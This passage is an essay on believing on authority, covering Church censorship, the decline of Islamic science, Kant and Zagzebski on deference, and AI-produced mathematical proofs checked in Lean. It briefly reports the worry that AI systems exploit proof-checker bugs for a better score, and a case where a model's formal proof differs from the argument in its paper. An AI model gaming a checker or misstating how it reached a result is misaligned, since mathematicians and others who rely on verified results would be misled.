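Between 1470 and 1539, the median Italian scholar had 93 publications, compared with 53 for Europe as a whole. Between 1680 and 1749, the Italian figure was 27 and the European one 51. Censorship mostly affected prominent people. The median censored author had about thirteen times as many publications as the median for all authors in the earlier period, and about six times as many in the later one. The paper suggests that talented people had moved to safer subjects, as the Roman mathematician Michelangelo Ricci did when he gave up mathematics for church law.

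To estimate how much of the decline was due to censorship, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which authors learn from the previous generation's books. Books are either acceptable to the Church or not, and the more common kind tends to spread. Without censorship, the tipping point comes when half of all books are unacceptable. If censors remove a fraction *β* of the unacceptable books, the tipping point rises to 1/(2 − *β*), or about 55 per cent at their estimated *β* of 0.18. In the model, 52 per cent of authors wrote unacceptable books before the Index. That share would have grown to 62 per cent by the last period without censorship, but instead it fell to 29 per cent.

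They conclude that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar in 1680–1749 would have been 6.0 instead of 4.2, an increase of 43 per cent. Other versions of the model give increases of between 27 and 59 per cent. Keeping income per person at its fifteenth-century level would have raised the figure by only 12 per cent. About half of the effect of censorship came from missing books, and half from authors and printers turning to acceptable work.

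The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is much less certain. The 43 per cent is easy to misread. An increase of 1.8 in a natural logarithm means about six times as many publications for a typical scholar, which is a lot to attribute to one cause. The result also depends on a starting share that lies just between two tipping points. If the true share had been 49 per cent, the model would predict that unacceptable books died out even without a censor. Library holdings also partly reflect which scholars later generations chose to reprint.

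### Law colleges and Islamic science

In the working paper *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science*, Chaney (2023) asks a similar question about the medieval Islamic world. He used library records, old biographical dictionaries and a database of Andalusian scholars to compile a list of 31,888 authors who died between 800 and 1500. Scientists fell from 4.0 per cent of those who died in the tenth century to 1.4 per cent of those who died in the fifteenth, while the share attached to madrasas, the colleges of Islamic law, rose from 0.2 to 7.2 per cent. In a seventeenth-century catalogue, commentaries on older works make up about 7 per cent of the books written before 1000 and about a third of the books from the fifteenth century.

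In Chaney's explanation, government offices had once employed people who knew mathematics and paid for translations of Greek science. From the eleventh century these offices shrank, and conservative religious scholars gained salaries, colleges and influence. Bright students then had good reason to study law. Both this change and the decline of science came later in the western Islamic world, which counts against explanations based on one shock to the whole region.

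Chaney admits that the data cannot cleanly identify the cause. The decline was also uneven. Scientists were as large a share of authors in the thirteenth century as in the eleventh, and their share fell most sharply after 1300, when the Mongols had already sacked Baghdad. He replies that the decline in the east began well before the Mongols arrived, but he allows that they may have made it worse. The analysis is based on fewer than a thousand scientists.

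Historians such as George Saliba and Sonja Brentjes deny that medieval science declined as once supposed. Qidwai (2024), in *History of science, religion and the 'big picture'*, says that the public still believes stories about science and Islam that historians have discredited. The Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation, argues that Islamic values helped science by leading scholars to reject Aristotle's natural philosophy. Duhem made a similar argument about Paris.

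A count of scientists does not measure the quality of their work. Ibn al-Shatir, who died in 1375, kept time for the great mosque in Damascus and worked out a model of the moon's motion that matches the one Copernicus used later. Other scientists also had religious roles, and by the fifteenth century about 60 per cent of those in Chaney's data were religious authorities. Chaney takes this to mean that science increasingly had to serve approved purposes, and timekeeping for prayer was clearly one of them.

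### Believing and punishing

Neither study measures how firmly people believed in mysteries, but both give some reason to think such belief was not the main problem. Chaney finds that biographers described 4.1 per cent of ninth-century authors as unusually religious, but 0.9 per cent of fifteenth-century ones. Biographers' habits may have changed, but if growing piety had displaced science, one would expect the share to rise.

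Italy, Spain and France were all Catholic and professed the same Trinity. Spain enforced censorship thoroughly, and the median number of publications per scholar in Spain and Portugal fell from 47 to 6 between 1470–1539 and 1680–1749. In France, where Rome struggled to enforce its Index, the median fell only from 83 to 62. Three cases are too few to be conclusive, especially as France was also growing more powerful while Spain declined, but they suggest that enforcement mattered more than doctrine.

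Censors also punished people who believed every mystery. Jacques-Hyacinthe Serry, a Dominican professor at Padua, belonged to the body that compiled the Index, yet several of his own books were put on it because of a quarrel with the Jesuits about grace. In Protestant England, the penalties were mostly for theological views. Isaac Newton privately rejected the Trinity and published nothing about it in his lifetime, but he was free to publish his physics.

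Belief and punishment are partly connected, though. Aquinas argued that if rulers execute people who forge coins, they may more justly execute obstinate heretics, since faith keeps the soul alive and money only supports the body. Someone who thinks eternal life depends on a doctrine has a motive to silence its critics that a geologist, say, does not have. Many Christians with the same belief have drawn the opposite conclusion because they thought faith has to be free.

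An authority can also decide a question and still preserve the losing argument. The Mishnah, the collection of law on which the Talmud comments, explains why it records individual opinions that the majority overruled. One reason is that a later court may agree with such an opinion and need something to rely on. Another, less generous reason, from Rabbi Judah, is that anyone who brings up the opinion can learn that it was overruled. In either case, students could still read the losing opinion, whereas in Rome in 1620 it was illegal to read Giordano Bruno.

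## Whether believing on authority demeans the believer

A forty-year-old man calls his mother every morning to ask what to wear. She has excellent taste, so he always looks good, but his friends still think something is wrong. They wouldn't think so if he were blind and asked his wife which tie matched his shirt.

People who object to believing on authority often see the believer as the man of forty, and may do so even if all her beliefs are true. On this view, a woman who accepts the Trinity on God's word might be right about God and still have demeaned herself.

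### Kant's guardians and Lessing's two hands

Immanuel Kant made this objection famous in *An Answer to the Question: What is Enlightenment?* (1784). He defined enlightenment as a person's emergence from "self-incurred immaturity", where immaturity is the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He blamed laziness and cowardice. If I have a book to understand things for me, a spiritual adviser to be my conscience and a doctor to choose my diet, he wrote, "I need not think, so long as I can pay". Other people then gladly become guardians, whom Kant compared to people who keep adults in a baby-walker and warn them against walking alone, although they would soon learn to walk after a few falls. He considered immaturity in religion the most harmful and dishonourable kind.

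Lessing went further and would have turned down the truth even from a perfect source. According to WIST, a site that traces quotations, he wrote in *Eine Duplik* (1778), during a dispute about religion, that a person's worth lies in honest effort to reach the truth and not in having it, since only the search extends our powers. In the English version on Quotewise, he imagines God holding all truth in his right hand and, in his left, only the drive to look for it, on condition that Lessing will always go wrong. He humbly chooses the left hand and says that pure truth is for God alone.

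In his 1917 lecture "Science as a Vocation", the German sociologist Max Weber said that a religious person must sooner or later make a "sacrifice of the intellect". He didn't despise people who made it. He said that anyone who could not bear to live without prophets could go back quietly to the old churches, which would welcome him. Weber thought this more honest than professors inventing substitutes for religion.

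The man of forty's situation may be objectionable in three ways. He loses independence, because he depends on his mother for something he could do himself. He loses understanding, because he gets the right answer without learning why one tie goes with a shirt and another doesn't. And he is exposed to domination, because he does whatever she says, and she could one day tell him to stop seeing his girlfriend. These complaints are separate, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

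### Depending on other people

Kant's definition excuses more believers than his tone suggests. He calls immaturity self-incurred only when a person has enough understanding but lacks the courage to use it. The blind man with the tie isn't a coward. If a mystery of faith is beyond every human mind, a woman who accepts it on trust is not neglecting an ability she has. The charge of self-incurred immaturity fits belief in the preambles better, since people could in principle prove those. It also fits anyone who has never asked herself why she thinks the message came from God.

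Aquinas thought that most people had too little time or talent to prove even the preambles of faith, the truths about God that reason can establish. Kant allows a person to postpone his own enlightenment for a while, but not to renounce it. If a farmer intends every year for fifty years to study metaphysics after the harvest, and never does, it is hard to say whether he has postponed enlightenment or renounced it.

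In *Fides et Ratio* (1998), an encyclical on faith and reason, Pope John Paul II argued that everyone is in the farmer's position about most things. Nobody can personally test all the scientific results that modern life relies on, or check the news firsthand. He admitted that such knowledge can seem imperfect and in need of improvement by collecting evidence. But he thought it could also be richer than evidence, because believing someone involves a relationship with them. A wife who believes what her husband tells her about his childhood learns some facts and also grows closer to him.

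This is a good answer to anyone who thinks dependence is shameful in itself, but it doesn't show that every case of dependence is wise. In 1784, when doctors bled patients for many complaints, a man who ignored his doctor might well have lived longer. Ignoring a doctor today would usually be a mistake, and the difference is in what doctors know, not in their patients' courage.

The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski gives a more ambitious defence in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Benton's *Believing on Authority* sets out how it begins. Like Plantinga, Zagzebski notes that people can't prove their own faculties reliable without using them. Everyone trusts them anyway, before thinking about it, and she considers it rational to continue. But a woman who cares about the truth has no good reason to trust her faculties merely because they are hers. She ought to trust other people's too if they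 seem just as good, and to take someone's word on a subject if he is better placed than she is to judge it. She uses her own judgement in deferring to him, as a ship's captain does when he hands over to a harbour pilot.

Benton doubts the account of rationality behind this. Zagzebski says that being rational means doing better what people naturally do. But people naturally avoid uncomfortable thoughts, as David Hume did when he played backgammon to escape his sceptical doubts. This might count as rational by her definition, and so might preferring one's own opinions. The criticism seems right, but it weakens her definition more than her conclusion, because a man who trusts his own eyes over his neighbour's only because they are his has still given no reason that bears on what is true.

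Zagzebski's argument answers much of the complaint that believing on authority gives up one's independence. Kant mocks people who let others think for them because it is comfortable. Someone who asks who is likely to know, and believes that person for that reason, is not being lazy, because she has used her own understanding.

### Replacing one's own reasons

Zagzebski's account of what deference involves is more controversial. She holds that when a person accepts an authority's belief, the fact that the authority believes it "replaces my other reasons" rather than simply being added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz, who had used it to explain political authority. When a policeman waves a driver through a junction, she follows his signal instead of the traffic lights, though she can still see them. Zagzebski likewise says that a person who defers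 need not forget her own reasons, but doesn't base her belief on them.

In *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) says the central argument for preemption, which also comes from Raz, is about track records. An authority makes fewer mistakes than the person who consults him, so she will make as few as he does only if she always follows him.

The chiffchaff and the willow warbler are small greenish birds that look almost the same. Suppose an expert identifies them correctly from photographs 95% of the time, an amateur does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both look at photographs of 1,000 birds, they will disagree about roughly 320 of them, and the expert will be right about 285 of those. An amateur who always follows the expert will get about 950 right, instead of about 700.

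Now suppose that she overrules him in 100 of their disagreements because she feels sure, and that how sure she feels is unrelated to whether she is right. She will gain about 11 correct answers and lose about 89, so overruling his better judgement will lower her score to 872.

But the two birds have different songs. Suppose that the amateur took the photographs herself, that half the birds were singing, and that she can identify them by song 99 times in 100. If she goes by song for the birds she heard and by the expert for the rest, she will get about 495 of the 500 singing birds right and 475 of the 500 silent ones. Her total of 970 is better than either could do from the photographs. Her judgement helps this time because she has evidence that the expert lacks, and because she knows which birds she heard.

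Her opinion is useful even without the songs. When she and the expert agree about a photograph, they are right about 665 times in 680, or nearly 98 per cent. When they disagree, he is right only 89 per cent of the time. She should give his answer in both cases. But if she can send some of the photographs to a second expert, she should send the ones they disagreed about, and she can identify those only if she has kept track of her own opinion. Raz's argument is sound about which answer to give, but it doesn't follow that she should be equally confident every time.

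Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, would replace preemption with a weighing of opinions, as a teacher weights tests and essays in a final mark. In his example, he puts the probability of a claim at 0.9, and Maria, who knows the subject better, puts it at 0.8. If her opinion deserves twice the weight of his, he should settle on (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9) ÷ 3, or about 0.833. If it deserves only a tenth more weight than his, he should settle on about 0.848. He can give his own opinion as little weight as he likes, so it need not suddenly stop counting at some point.

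Averaging suits this example because he and Maria are judging the same evidence. It would not suit the birdwatchers, because their independent agreement should make the amateur more confident than the expert's word alone would. Still, Dougherty persuasively explains that preemption seems attractive because investigating what an expert already knows is often a waste of time. This is a practical reason not to start investigating, but it doesn't justify discarding evidence one already has.

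Jäger adds that human authorities may not know what the people who consult them know. The Polish philosopher Joseph Bocheński remembered planning a long flight when he was learning to fly. He had calculated carefully that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński obeyed, which was probably sensible because the instructor knew the route by heart, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons for the original plan.

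### Preemption when the authority is God

An all-knowing God would already have considered everybody's reasons, and a believer has little evidence of her own about how many persons there are in God. Jäger says that moderate critics of preemption (letting an authority's word replace one's own reasons) accept it in circumstances like these, where one party is clueless and the other is highly reliable. A mystery of faith therefore looks like the best possible case for preemption.

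Locke raised the difficulty that a believer must first judge whether a message is God's. Benton points out that Zagzebski's account of trust assumes the hearer knows who is speaking. A woman who suddenly feels that God wants her to move to the seaside has to consider whether the idea comes from God or from her own liking for the seaside. She might compare it with scripture, ask people who have judged such matters well, and look at how her tradition has handled similar claims. She has to weigh this kind of evidence before she can let God's word replace her own reasons.

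What a source tells a believer is also evidence about the source. Zagzebski herself discusses a doctor who has always been sensible and one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills. The patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. But if he had truly put aside all his own reasons about pills, he would have to swallow them. Jäger describes Thomas Grundmann's reply that people can always use reasons from outside the subject. The patient could, for instance, ask another doctor or notice that the advice contradicts itself. That would often work, but a person who hears a voice telling her to hurt a child should not have to look for a contradiction before she doubts that it comes from God.

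The same goes for arguments that a doctrine is impossible, since even Leibniz agreed that God would not reveal something that reason had disproved. A believer who dismissed such arguments because God had spoken would be dismissing part of the evidence about whether God had spoken. Weber's phrase fits best here, because a believer who finds an objection convincing and accepts the doctrine anyway gives up a judgement she has made. She would sacrifice nothing by accepting a doctrine about God's inner life if she had no opinion on the subject.

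### Having the answer and understanding it

According to Jäger, discussions of authority have concentrated on belief and knowledge and neglected understanding, by which he means grasping how the parts of a subject fit together. A good teacher usually doesn't want pupils to replace all their reasons with her word. Suppose a boy thinks that heavy things fall faster because he has seen a stone land before a feather. If he drops that reason and believes his teacher when she says he is wrong, he will have the truth but won't be able to explain why the feather fell more slowly. A better teacher tells him that air holds the feather back, so that he can explain what he accurately observed.

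On this view, an authority ought to be willing and able to help people achieve their aims. Jäger thinks that even somebody who lacks the answers can be an authority of this kind, as Socrates was when he used questions to show people what was wrong with their opinions. He also warns that too great a distance between an expert and a learner may prevent the learner from benefiting, and no distance could be greater than the one between God and a human being.

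In the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas considers the objection that God, who provides for each creature according to its nature, should not give people truths they cannot investigate. He replies that even imperfect knowledge of the noblest things makes the soul much more perfect. This idea goes back to Aristotle, who said that a brief glimpse of someone we love gives more pleasure than a clear view of other things. Similarly, a man whose daughter has been missing for years would gladly give up everything he knows about Roman coins for a postcard in her handwriting, even if rain had washed out most of the words. This shows that people can value knowledge they only partly understand, though they may still lose something by not understanding the rest.

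In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that it is not degrading to receive what one could not have reached alone. He thought that water flows downwards by its own nature but that the moon draws it into tides. He took this as a sign that things in nature are perfected partly by what they do themselves and partly by what something higher does to them. He says that human beings likewise reach their perfection partly by learning from God, and that they have to begin as pupils do, by believing the teacher.

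Kant accepted that children need teaching, but complained that people remain under guidance long after nature has made them adults. Aquinas thinks that nobody grows up in relation to God in this life, so the schooling should last until death. Someone who doesn't share his view of heaven will see this guidance as permanent, since no living person has ever completed it.

Aquinas also gives a moral reason for revealing mysteries. Some people think so highly of their own intelligence that they assume whatever seems true to them is true and whatever seems false is false. Having to accept something that exceeds their understanding teaches them modesty. Lessing, in the passage on Quotewise, says nearly the opposite, that possessing the truth makes people "passive, indolent, and proud". These are claims about psychology, and both could be true of the same believer, who may be modest about her own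 mind because she can't explain the Trinity and also proud of belonging to the Church that teaches it.

Lessing's choice of the search over the truth makes sense for some questions. A man who enjoys crosswords doesn't want the answers printed beside the clues. But a mother whose child has meningitis would take the answer immediately, and she wouldn't care that searching for a cure might have extended someone's powers. Since Aquinas thinks that salvation depends on the mysteries, he would count them among the questions where having the answer matters more than searching for it.

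Lessing also accepts that he will always be wrong, which is even stranger. Arendt (1968) explains in *Men in Dark Times* that he had given up wanting final results, because reaching a truth ends the movement of thinking, and that he wrote to set other people thinking for themselves. This describes a certain kind of critic very well, but it is doubtful as a general claim about truth. Anselm was sure that God had become man before he wrote his book about why. His belief didn't stop him thinking, although it did settle his conclusion in advance.

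Lessing has a better argument in *The Education of the Human Race*. In GHDI's English text, he suggests that even if God gave the first man the idea of one God, people could not have kept it intact for long, because they had not reached it by their own thinking. Once they began to reason about it, they divided the one God into many. This is a guess about history, but something similar seems to have happened to the evangelicals who said in the Ligonier survey both that God is three persons and that God created Jesus. People who hold a truth without understanding it may lose it without noticing, so even someone who cares only about having the right doctrine has a reason to try to understand it.

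### Power over the person who trusts

A person who trusts an expert gives him power over her. Jäger cites Jennifer Lackey's work on "predatory experts", who exploit that power. Larry Nassar, a doctor for the American gymnastics team, sexually abused at least 265 girls and young women. Priests who abused children also relied on the trust that came with their position. Preemption would be dangerous advice for anyone who trusts such a man, because following it means letting his assurance replace her own sense that something is wrong. A defender of preemption can reply that Nassar's medical knowledge gave him no authority over what a patient felt or whether she consented. That is true, but a frightened fourteen-year-old may not be able to make that distinction.

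Lackey also describes people who grow up among terrorists or white supremacists. Such a person may sincerely conclude that the leaders around him are most likely to know the truth, and Zagzebski's principles then seem to require him to believe them. Jäger answers that a real authority must actually be better placed to know the truth, so these leaders are not authorities. He admits that this doesn't help people choose the right authorities.

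Dougherty tries to remove submission from faith. He distinguishes an expert's authority, such as that of someone who knows about horses, from a sergeant's authority over a private. He argues that people should believe God as they believe an expert, because God knows what is true and wants what is good for them, not because he is the "Big Boss". He also doubts that God could have a sergeant's authority over people who had not granted it. This view is almost exactly the opposite of the one in Kierkegaard's essay on the apostle, and it is easier to reconcile with self-respect, since a patient who believes a diagnosis isn't taking orders. Many theologians would object that a creator does have a right to command.

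The Catholic Church addressed religious coercion in *Dignitatis Humanae*, the Second Vatican Council's 1965 declaration on religious freedom. The bishops declared that nobody may force a person to act against his conscience in religion, or prevent him from acting on it within the limits of public order. They based this right on human dignity and said that even people who make no effort to find the truth keep it. They also argued that faith is by its nature a free act, so forcing someone to recite a creed does not make him trust God.

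Aquinas had reasoned the same way but made an exception. He held that nobody should force unbelievers to accept the faith, because believing depends on the will. But he thought rulers could compel people who had once accepted the faith to keep it, as they could compel people to keep a promise. The bishops of 1965 made no such exception, and they acknowledged that Christians had sometimes acted against the spirit of the gospel. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, who led the traditionalist opposition, thought the bishops had contradicted earlier popes.

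The declaration answers a believer who fears the police, but it offers less to one who fears losing her job at a Catholic university, or her family. It also leaves in place the arrangement that Kant condemned most strongly, in which the clergy of one age bind themselves to an unalterable creed to keep their guardianship over the people. He called this a crime against human nature that no parliament or treaty could make valid, because one generation has no right to stop the next from correcting its mistakes. Catholics regard the creed of Nicaea as unalterable. They can say that they are preserving something God told them, and that anyone who disagrees may leave. But Kant was worried about the next generation, and a person who leaves has no further say in what her Church teaches them.

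Kant proposed that a clergyman should teach his church's doctrines in the pulpit and criticise them freely in print. If he found them contrary to the heart of religion, he would have to resign. This keeps inquiry open, but a congregation may be learning its faith from a man who only half believes it. It also depends on the government allowing such criticism. Kant praised Frederick the Great for letting people argue as much as they liked so long as they obeyed. In 1794 the next king reprimanded Kant for his writings on religion, and Kant promised to stop, a promise he kept until the king died.

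The arguments about God's perfect knowledge don't answer this last complaint, because the people who might abuse a believer's trust are the humans who speak for God. Being able to ask questions, hear the other side and leave without ruin protects her. If she can do these things and has good reason to think the source knows, believing on authority need not demean her any more than asking about his tie demeans the blind man. But she is worse off than the man of forty in one respect. He could ask his mother why the brown tie is wrong, and by the end of the month he might not need to telephone her. If the mysteries are what Aquinas says they are, nobody on earth can teach the believer to work them out for herself.

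## How far AI answers resemble revealed truths

AI systems have begun to give mathematicians answers that no human had found and that, in some cases, nobody can yet explain. Mathematics is a good subject for comparing such answers with revealed truths, because people agree more about what settles a question there than in other subjects.

In May 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The question had been open since 1946. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, other researchers adapted the technique within a week to disprove another major conjecture.

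Ten more results followed on 1 August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes new limits on how densely spheres can fill a space of many dimensions. An unreleased model found all ten arguments using about $2,000 of computing at the company's own prices. People at OpenAI used the same model to write up the arguments, and it then translated each proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the write-ups total 249 pages and that the Lean versions leave no step unproven.

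On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof. It also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

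Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line. Mathematicians care about this because of what it implies about prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, while an estimate that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if Riemann was right, the error in the estimate for primes up to *x* is less than √*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π for every *x* of at least 2,657. For a million, that limit is about 550.

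Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released a four-page note and Lean code, but no paper. The code runs to 17 million lines, which would take 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge admits that he does not yet understand all the arguments.

The British Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers had worried about something like this some months earlier. The Decoder quotes him as saying it felt "not particularly pleasant" when an AI model twice solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. His larger fear, described in a post about the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, is that fewer people will spend years becoming experts, so that in a decade or two there could be a vast mathematical literature and no human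 community that really understands it. More than 3,000 mathematicians have signed the declaration. Its signatories call on researchers to be open about their use of AI, protect authors' rights, and keep people responsible for mathematical results. Gowers broadly supports the declaration but has not signed it.

### What a proof checker checks

A mathematician who uses Lean writes a statement and then a proof of it, in steps small enough for a computer to check. A short program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any does not follow. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether a firm's accounts balance without knowing the firm's business.

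The same article describes how hard this was for people. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no way of stacking equal balls is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees studied it for four years and reported that they were 99 per cent sure. Hales then started a project to check it by machine, which took from 2003 to 2014, whereas one of the programs that checked the Riemann proof needed 28 minutes.

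Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of a project that Kevin Buzzard runs at Imperial College London, rejects two simple opinions about such checks. One is that any theorem with Lean code is certainly true. The other is that the code tells us little, because Lean has had a bug and AI systems will exploit bugs if they get a better score that way. Buzzard proposes four tests:

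1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one.
4. The proof is valid and does not exploit a fault in Lean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's proof passed four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem matched the one in the library, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Both communities declared "full confidence" in it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, will wait at least two years after publication and will also require general acceptance among mathematicians.

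A computer can do most of this work, but only people can decide whether a formal statement means what it should. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0 when using them. Someone could therefore give a valid one-line proof that "the balance minus the withdrawal is at least zero" and wrongly conclude that no bank customer can ever be overdrawn.

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the forces between particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists, meaning that it has a sound mathematical construction. Five physicists examined the claim. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to show that the construction was Yang–Mills theory. They had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed.

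Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, still objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's proof is not what the Clay Institute's problem asks for. The official description excludes one weak kind of existence proof unless the author also establishes further properties, and Woit says OpenAI's proof is of that kind. One of the five physicists, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the description. So experts disagree about what the theorem amounts to, even though the formal proof is not in question.

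### A true theorem with the wrong explanation

A Lean check also leaves open why a theorem is true. A reader who wants to know that will turn to the paper that comes with the code, but the paper's argument can be wrong even when Lean accepts the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with school algebra. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a bad proof of this, which factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to turn the proof into Lean. The factorisation is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a proof that Lean accepted. Anyone who saw the Lean certificate beside the original argument might have thought that Lean had checked that argument.

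Bastounis and his co-authors found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about ninety years. At one point the paper claims an estimate that needs four extra derivatives (a measure of how smooth a function is), while the Lean code proves a weaker estimate that needs five. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They do not say the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

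A mathematician who reads that paper therefore knows that the theorem is true, but must trust the model's explanation of why until she has worked through it herself. Anselm was in much the same position, since he was surer that God had become man than of his arguments for it.

### Machines as authorities

Outside mathematics there is usually no kernel to check an answer, so people have to decide how much to trust it based on its source. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that some AI systems already count as epistemic authorities, since they are more reliable than their users in some field and can help them find out what is true. He then asks whether users should accept preemption, which means letting the system's answer replace their own reasons. The case for preemption looks even stronger with AI than with human experts, because a machine doesn't get tired and can improve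 much faster than a person.

But Lange argues that the usual objections get stronger too. Someone consulting a human expert may know something the expert has overlooked, but users will tend to assume that an AI system that is nearly always right has already considered everything. People who grow up among bad authorities find it hard to recognize them as bad, and it is harder still if a system also selects what they read and never sounds unsure. Someone who sets aside her own reasons and accepts a doctor's verdict can ask him for his reasons, but if an opaque system supplies only the verdict, she ends up with none.

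So Lange thinks the user should add the system's answer to her own evidence. In practice, he says, she should defer to a system with a proven advantage unless one of four things is true. Suppose a hospital has a system that reads chest X-rays better than its doctors do. A doctor there should not simply defer to it if the patient is a child and the makers tested the system only on adults, if it has repeatedly missed one type of fracture, if a good radiologist disagrees with it, or if she knows something it probably did not take into account, such as that the patient's sister saw him swallow a coin.

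This is sensible advice, though it is closer to preemption than Lange suggests. When none of the four conditions holds, his doctor accepts the answer, as she would if she had let it replace her reasons. The difference is that she keeps her own opinion to help her notice the exceptions. Lange hopes this will stop experts from losing their skill. It may, but a doctor who has agreed with the machine five hundred times in a row will probably look less carefully at the next picture, whatever theory of deference she holds.

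Lange does not discuss revelation, but his four conditions show how little protection a person has when an answer is beyond her. She is unlikely to notice recurring errors in answers she can't follow, or to have evidence the source missed. She can still ask whether the source has proved reliable in the field the question belongs to, and whether an equally good source disagrees. A believer who hears of a second revelation faces that kind of disagreement.

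Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, because an expert has to understand the subject, and accurate predictions are not enough. At most, they say, a person and a system together can count as an expert, if the person has learned to use the system well.

Scripture also describes people who told a truth they did not understand. In the Gospel of John, the high priest Caiaphas advises that one man should die for the people. He is talking about politics, but the evangelist says that he was prophesying Christ's death without knowing it. Christians who accept this think that God, who did understand the prophecy, was speaking through him. If Ferrario and his colleagues are right about AI systems, there may be nobody behind an AI's answer who understands it, and a listener can only go by the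 system's record or check the answer.

The anthropologist Webb Keane and the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro compare chatbots to divination. Diviners put a question to something like a handful of thrown shells and take what happens as a reply. The ethnographer E. E. Evans-Pritchard described a careful version among the Azande of central Africa, who gave poison to a chicken and asked whether, say, a neighbour had bewitched a sick man. If the chicken died, the answer was yes. They then gave poison to a second chicken and reversed the question, so it had to survive to confirm the answer. If both birds died, they threw out the verdict.

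A cautious person can do the same with a chatbot by asking a question twice in different words. This test catches answers that come from chance, but not those that come from a steady bias. The Azande had another check on accusations of witchcraft, though only after the suspect had died. They believed that a witch carried a particular substance in his belly, so relatives could open the body and clear the family's name if the substance wasn't there. Mathematicians can check a model's proof as soon as they have it, without asking the model.

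In *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), Pope Leo XIV expresses concern about ready-made answers and about the apparent objectivity and opacity of AI systems. His Church also asks people to accept mysteries, but these are opaque in a different way. A mystery of faith is an obscure statement from a speaker whom believers think they know, whereas an AI system can give a clear statement, such as that a lump is harmless, through a process that nobody can follow. Lessing would have shared the worry about ready-made answers, since a boy who copies the right answer, 391, from his teacher still can't multiply.

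### Whether the source can err or deceive

Keane and Shapiro compare AI with a religious practice, and Lange compares it with human experts. This report's own comparison, with the mysteries of faith, goes further than either of theirs.

Aquinas thinks that God cannot be mistaken and does not lie, so the doubt about a revelation is whether God really said it. The earlier calculation used *s* for the probability that he did. With an AI system, a user has to multiply *s* by *q*, the probability that what the source says is true, which is 1 for a revelation. When a chatbot's answer is on the screen, *s* is practically 1, so people ought to argue about *q*.

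A believer who is 90 per cent sure that God has spoken and a user whose system is right nine times in ten could be about equally confident in what they are told. But the user can check how reliable her system is by asking it two hundred questions whose answers she will learn next month and counting how many it got right, while the believer can't run a similar test of whether God spoke.

The count will mislead the user if the questions it covers were easier than the one she cares about. This could happen with OpenAI's October release, in which about 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, as Xena notes. A reader could judge the other manuscripts by these, as Dharmakīrti judged scripture on karma by its record on suffering, and it helps that the same kind of model produced them all. But the model may have failed to formalise some of the others because they contain mistakes, and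 then the formalised ones would make the rest look more reliable than they are. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had no Lean code, but three is only the number of bad manuscripts that somebody found in the first weeks.

Selecting one answer from many does no harm if the answer can be properly checked. A correct proof picked from 4,000 attempts is as good as one found on the first attempt, whereas the swindler with 1,024 investors looked well informed through luck alone.

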